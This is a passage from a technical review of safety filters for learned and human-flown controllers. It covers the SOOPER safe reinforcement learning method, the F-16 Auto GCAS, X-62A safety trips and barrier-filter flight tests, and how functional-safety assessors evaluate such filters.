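SOOPER, a method by Wendl and colleagues, is designed to forbid fewer states and make the learner more aware of interventions. It starts from a prior policy, a cautious controller that keeps the expected cost within a budget d under every model consistent with the initial data. This policy can come from a crude simulator or recorded data.

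While the machine runs, SOOPER adds up the cost so far and estimates the cost still to come. Let Q(x, u) be a pessimistic estimate of the expected cost of applying u now and following the prior from then on. It includes a penalty for model uncertainty. At step t, the learner's input goes through if

c₀ + γc₁ + … + γ^{t−1}c_{t−1} + γ^t Q(x, u) < d

and otherwise the prior takes over. Leaving the discount aside, suppose the budget is 25 and the run has cost 12 so far. If the proposed input followed by the prior would cost at most 8 more, the total is 20 and the learner continues. If the estimate is 15, the total is 27 and the prior takes over. Because the prior only has to be affordable from the next state on, the learner can visit places that the prior itself would avoid.

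After each episode, SOOPER updates its model of the machine and trains the learner in simulated episodes on that model. A simulated episode ends as soon as the prior would take over, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have collected from there. Like a correction penalty, this estimate lets training account for the reward lost to an intervention, but it has no weight to tune. The learner is therefore trained to avoid interventions only when it can safely get more reward than the prior.

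Wendl and colleagues tested this by removing the early endings. On two simulated tasks, the learner then kept proposing unsafe behaviour, because its training gave no sign that the prior was stepping in. With the early endings, the prior took over less and less often.

The learner also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. The data it collects there reduce the uncertainty penalty in Q, so the rule, unlike a filter with a fixed safe set, permits more behaviour in later episodes.

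### What SOOPER guarantees

Let J* be the expected reward of the best policy within the budget and J_n the expected reward in episode n. The regret after N episodes is the total shortfall, and Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σ (J* − J_n) ≤ O(Γ^{7/2} √N)

Γ measures how much could be learned about the machine from the data, and it grows with N. If Γ grew slowly enough to ignore, four times as many episodes would halve the average shortfall per episode. This average shrinks to zero only if Γ^{7/2} grows more slowly than √N. Unlike the filtering theorem, this bound covers performance during learning as well as at the end.

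The proof also makes demanding assumptions. It requires a known limit B on the kernel norm of the machine's behaviour, the same constant that engineers have no reliable way to obtain. With high probability, the prior must incur no more cost than the optimal policy from every state, not just the usual starting states. The experiments used an ensemble of neural networks to estimate uncertainty, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

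Wendl and colleagues ran SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. The race car's prior came from a low-fidelity model that ignored the forces between tyres and ground, which the test model included. SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout learning on all five tasks. On each task, no other method that stayed within the limit achieved clearly higher reward. The comparison included SAILR, an earlier method that also switches to a backup policy, and two standard algorithms for learning under a safety limit, but no predictive or reachability filter.

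SOOPER was also trained directly on a real remote-controlled race car. The car received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward and stayed within the budget. In a second experiment, it started from a prior trained on about ten minutes of real driving data and again improved on that prior within the budget.

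In one simulated test relevant to ordinary filters, a robot had to reach a goal half as wide as the one its prior had trained on. With a hand-written braking policy as the fallback, the robot stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than with SOOPER. A fallback that makes progress on the task can therefore reduce performance less than one that only stops the robot.

### Two meanings of optimal

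SOOPER and the filtering theorem partly solve different problems:

| | Learning under a perfect filter | SOOPER |
|---|---|---|
| Safety promise | No violation at any step | Expected discounted cost of at most d in every episode |
| Required in advance | A filter that blocks exactly the unsafe inputs | A safe prior and a calibrated model |
| Optimal means | Best of all controllers that never violate | Best of all policies within the budget |
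| Reward during learning | No guarantee | Bounded regret |

A safety budget allows some violations, especially late ones, which count for less because of discounting. The best policy within the budget may commit some violations to get a higher reward. In the race car task, the safety cost of hitting a tyre is the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch adds little to the total. The costs reported for the simulated tasks are averages over 128 runs, which can hide a few bad runs.

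Setting SOOPER's budget to zero would make the prior control the machine at every step, because costs and uncertainty penalties are never negative and their sum can't be below zero. This setting therefore doesn't turn SOOPER into a filter. Wendl and colleagues list high-probability constraints on particular states as future work.

As stated, the two theorems don't apply to the same systems. SOOPER's proof assumes Gaussian noise, which can push a system into any state. Under such noise, no starting state guarantees that the system stays safe, so the largest safe set in the filtering theorem is empty. Wendl and colleagues note that their assumption extends to a wider class of noise, which would include bounded noise.

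The criticism that safety filters lack a guarantee of optimality holds for the filters that engineers build in practice from coarse models. These filters can at best reach the optimum within their restrictions. But the missing guarantee doesn't show that they perform worse than SOOPER, and no experiment has compared the two on equal terms.

The simulated race car would suit such a comparison. Both methods would start with the same simple model, which omits tyre forces, the same data and the same cautious policy, which would serve as SOOPER's prior and the filter's backup policy. The filter's learner would train with the filter on and be penalised for corrections, and the filter would update its error bound after each episode, as SOOPER updates its model. Repeating the test with increasing tyre forces would show how quickly each method loses reward as the simple model becomes less accurate.

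The safety requirement also has to be the same. If a violation has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount is close enough to 1 to ignore, the expected cost is the probability of a violation. A budget of 0.01 for SOOPER then matches the requirement of a filter designed to keep 99% of runs free of violations. The experimenters would record the reward from the first episode on, the share of runs with any violation, and the rate of change of the inputs. A learner with a filter built on the exact model would show how much reward is available. Confirming the 99% with 95% confidence would take about 300 runs of each finished controller, all without a violation, which is easy in simulation but a lot of driving for a real car.

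## Evidence from aircraft and other machines in service

Laboratory tests can't show whether safety filters work in everyday use. Fisac and colleagues flew their quadrotors indoors under motion capture, and Hewing and colleagues ran their race cars on a single track. One filter has been in service for years on the F-16 fighter jet, but it supervises human pilots rather than a learning-based controller.

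### A filter around F-16 pilots

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they pass out in a hard turn, become disoriented or focus too long on a target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force attributed 75% of F-16 fatalities and 26% of aircraft losses to such crashes. The Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014.

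The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) carries a map of terrain heights and constantly predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Demonstration of how the Auto GCAS works*, the system takes over when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the ground is no longer a threat. The pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time.

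Auto GCAS is a switching filter. The terrain map provides the constraint, the roll and pull-up are the backup policy, and the path prediction is the low-fidelity model.

A simple calculation shows how late such a filter can act. Suppose a jet dives at speed V and angle γ with its wings level, and pulls up at n g without changing speed. Before it levels off, it loses a height of

(V²/g) ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

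A jet diving at 200 m/s and 30 degrees loses about 135 m of altitude in a 5-g pull-up. If the designers could count on only 4 g, it would lose about 180 m. Because the jet sinks 100 m every second in the dive, the filter would then have to act almost half a second earlier.

The U.S. Air Force wanted its automatic ground collision avoidance system to act as late as possible, and required that it activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks avoiding nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft. Safety filters usually have the opposite priority, but fighter pilots often fly low or dive at targets on purpose, and they might switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

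*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines a last-second recovery as one in which the aircraft comes close to a safety buffer above the terrain without entering it, and at least one control reaches its maximum. The second condition is there because a recovery that needs less than full control started too early.

### Saves and unwanted activations

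The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 ground collisions, but that figure is the system's expected capability, not a measured fall in crashes.

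Whether an incident counts as a save is partly a matter of judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing* describes three incidents between 2016 and 2021 involving the F-22, which has a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin is sure of only one.

Nobody can know what would have happened without the system. In two other incidents that Popular Science reports, pilots who had passed out came round during the automatic pull-up and helped with the recovery, and they might have woken in time anyway. Most saves are still fairly convincing, because the system takes over only when a hard pull will barely clear the ground, and a pilot who is unconscious or looking elsewhere at that moment has almost no chance of doing the same.

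A list of saves is weaker evidence of the system's overall effect, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. To measure that effect, researchers would need crash rates per flight hour for comparable jets with and without the system.

*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a version of the system that NASA designed and tuned for light aircraft. The system prevented a collision in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated dangerous situations, leaving about 900 collisions.

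They also checked when the system would have activated on more than 8,000 recorded flights, totalling over 3,000 hours. On over 30% of the flights, it would have activated unnecessarily at least once, mostly near airports. Some of these activations came during practice landings in which the aircraft touched down and took off again, and others during training for emergency landings. Errors in the recorded altitudes also caused some false activations, so the rate on a real aircraft could be lower.

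Hook and colleagues conclude that the system protects very well but needs more tuning. Light aircraft approach the ground on every flight, so a filter for them has to distinguish a landing from a crash. These results don't give the nuisance rate of the F-16 system, which is tuned differently and has a different purpose.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

Aviation engineers usually call a safety filter run-time assurance. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) explain in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* that it is appealing for learned controllers because testing alone might take hundreds of billions of hours to show that an autonomous controller is safe.

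The main full-size test aircraft for such controllers is the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. When the aircraft approaches a limit, systems that its operators call safety trips disconnect the experimental controller, stabilise the jet and give control to a safety pilot. The Air Current reports that the trips monitor over 200 limits and date from the late 1990s, long before anyone installed AI in the jet. The limits restrict experiments to part of what the aircraft can do, which leaves the pilot room to recover.

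AI controllers first flew the jet in December 2022. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency that ran the programme, reported no major problems but some differences from simulation. In September 2023 the AI flew mock dogfights against a human pilot in an ordinary F-16. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

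Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the AI's simulated fights had no rule against overloading the airframe, and engineers added one before the live flights.

The published safety results are good but incomplete. Kohler writes that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, and FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports DARPA's statement that the AI broke no training rules. Neither gives the number of automatic trips, which can disconnect the AI without pilot action. Officials also declined to say who won the dogfights, citing classification.

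In later tests, in autumn 2025, at least five AI controllers flew about six flights in which they tried to evade simulated missiles. The crew took over when the controller had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded safety parameters. Aerospace America also doesn't report how often each of these happened. One controller surprised the crew by banking right and pushing the nose over to turn left, which lifted them out of their seats.

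Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target in eight flights. A parallel programme in April 2026 tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that users set. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* doesn't describe how the rules work or how often they intervened. Most of these accounts come from the organisations that ran the tests or built the equipment, which have little reason to publicise failures.

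The trips do show that engineers can separate safety from performance on a real aircraft. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory says the team can update an AI controller after a flight and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. But a trip ends the AI's control, and a human then has to fly the aircraft home. A filter on an uncrewed aircraft would have to keep it safe without human help, ideally while the learned controller continues its task.

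### A barrier filter on the same jet

A safety filter flew on the X-62A in September 2024, though with a human pilot at the controls. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe 14 tests over five flights and believe theirs was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

Their filter's model treats the jet as a point mass with eight state variables and two inputs, roll rate and load factor (the g-force the pilot feels). It ignores wind and assumes that the aircraft always points exactly where it is going. The backup policy is a level 180-degree turn. Like a rollout-based filter, this one simulates the backup policy at every step, and it records the smallest safety margin h along the way. It then mixes the two commands:

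u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = exp(−β max{0, h})

Far from any limit, λ is close to zero, so the pilot flies normally. When βh falls to 0.69, the pilot and the backup policy have equal weight, and at h = 0 the backup policy has full control. Mixing takes less computation than searching for the closest safe input, because the filter doesn't need the gradient of h.

The bank angle of the turn affects how early the filter has to act. A level turn at speed V and bank angle φ has a radius of V²/(g tan φ). A jet flying directly toward a boundary at 200 m/s therefore needs about 2.4 km to turn parallel to it at a 60-degree bank, and 4.1 km at 45 degrees.

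The pilot tried to break through an altitude floor, a ceiling and the boundary of a permitted area. The filter prevented every attempt. In one test it enforced the floor, the boundary and a 4 g limit at the same time. This is strong evidence that a very simple model can be enough for these constraints, even when the pilot is trying to violate them. However, with only 14 successes, the failure rate could still be as high as nearly one in five at 95% confidence.

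The measured load factor exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, although Singletary and colleagues describe the constraints as satisfied in all tests. In the model, the load factor approaches the commanded value without overshooting, so the filter limited only the command, but the real aircraft did overshoot. Setting the filter's limit slightly below the true limit would probably have prevented this, as constraint tightening does in a predictive filter.

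The filter also began acting well before the jet reached the altitude floor, and the jet bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against the filter. Giving the backup policy more control would reduce the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limits.

### Routine use and demonstrations

The examples from aviation differ in who controls the machine and how far the filter has got:

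| System | Main controller | What the filter does | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Human pilot | Switches to a pull-up | In service since 2014 |
| X-62A safety trips | Learned controller, among others | Hand over to a safety pilot | Routine protection for test flights |
| X-62A barrier filter | Human pilot | Mixes in a level turn | Flight tests |
| Drones imitating spacecraft | Learned controller | Limits position and velocity | Demonstration |
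| Barrier filter on an X-62 model | Learned controller | Avoids collisions and forbidden areas | Simulation |

Of these, the drone tests come closest to fully testing a safety filter around a learned controller. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used drones to test neural networks trained to inspect a spacecraft, while run-time assurance enforced the constraints. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) ran a neural network and a filter based on a simple model in a more detailed simulation of the X-62, built from flight data. Combining them on the real jet would be a natural next test.

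Safety filters for human operators are also common outside military aviation. Many new cars brake automatically if the driver fails to react to an obstacle. Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system, which warns the pilots and recommends a manoeuvre but does not take control.

Documented use on machines under human or conventional control shows that sensors, simple predictions and backup manoeuvres can work for years. This is weaker evidence that they will work with learned controllers, which may push a machine towards its limits far more often than a trained pilot does. Hess and colleagues say that industry's use of safety filters is still limited.

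### What safety assessors ask for

Before a company can sell a safety-critical machine, it usually has to show that its control system meets functional-safety standards. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 apply to road vehicles. Hess and colleagues summarise their central requirement as a demonstrable reduction of risk to an acceptable level A:

R · P₁ · P₂ · P₃ ≤ A

R is how often the machine behaves hazardously, P₁ the chance that this leads to a critical event, P₂ the chance that nothing can control the event, and P₃ the chance that severe harm follows. A safety filter mainly reduces P₂.

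Suppose a delivery robot makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 hours. One mistake in ten leads to a critical event, half of the critical events are uncontrollable, and a fifth of the uncontrollable ones cause severe harm. The robot then causes severe harm once every 100,000 hours on average. A filter that lowers P₂, the share of critical events that are uncontrollable, from 50% to 1% reduces the rate of severe harm to once every 5 million hours.

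To claim such an improvement, the company needs more than a theorem about the filter. It has to:

- identify the hazards and specify the conditions in which the machine may operate;
- show that the safe set and the error bound are valid throughout those conditions;
- detect when the machine is about to leave them, and bring it to a safe state;
- document tests of the whole system, including its sensors.

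Learned components make the second task harder because their training data has gaps and engineers often can't explain a network's decisions. Assessors accept a filter partly because it can contain these problems in the main controller, but a filter with a learned backup policy or error bound has the same problems itself. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for supervisory logic that may include backup functions without AI. A fixed pull-up like Auto GCAS's fits this description much more easily than a neural network does.

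Probabilistic guarantees are also hard to use in the risk formula, which requires the probability of losing control in a critical event. A 95% interval for the model error at each state doesn't give that probability, because critical events may occur mostly in states where the interval is wrong. A 90% probability that an error bound holds everywhere doesn't give it either, because the theorem doesn't cover the remaining 10%, where the bound may fail.

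Ideally, a filter with a proven safe set reduces P₂ to zero. Hess and colleagues point out that this requires complete knowledge of the disturbances and exact measurements, so a real filter can only lower P₂. They also warn that proving a safe set can take as much effort as validating the controller it supervises. It is still unknown whether filters reduce the total amount of testing.

Assessors also have to consider accidents that the filter itself might cause. Hobbs and colleagues examined a planned test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation behind a human leader, with a filter to prevent collisions. They considered whether each command could be dangerous if it was missing, came in the wrong situation, came too early or late, or lasted too long or too briefly. A filter that passes a test for missed interventions can still fail in any of the other three ways, for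 example by turning away from one aircraft into the path of another.
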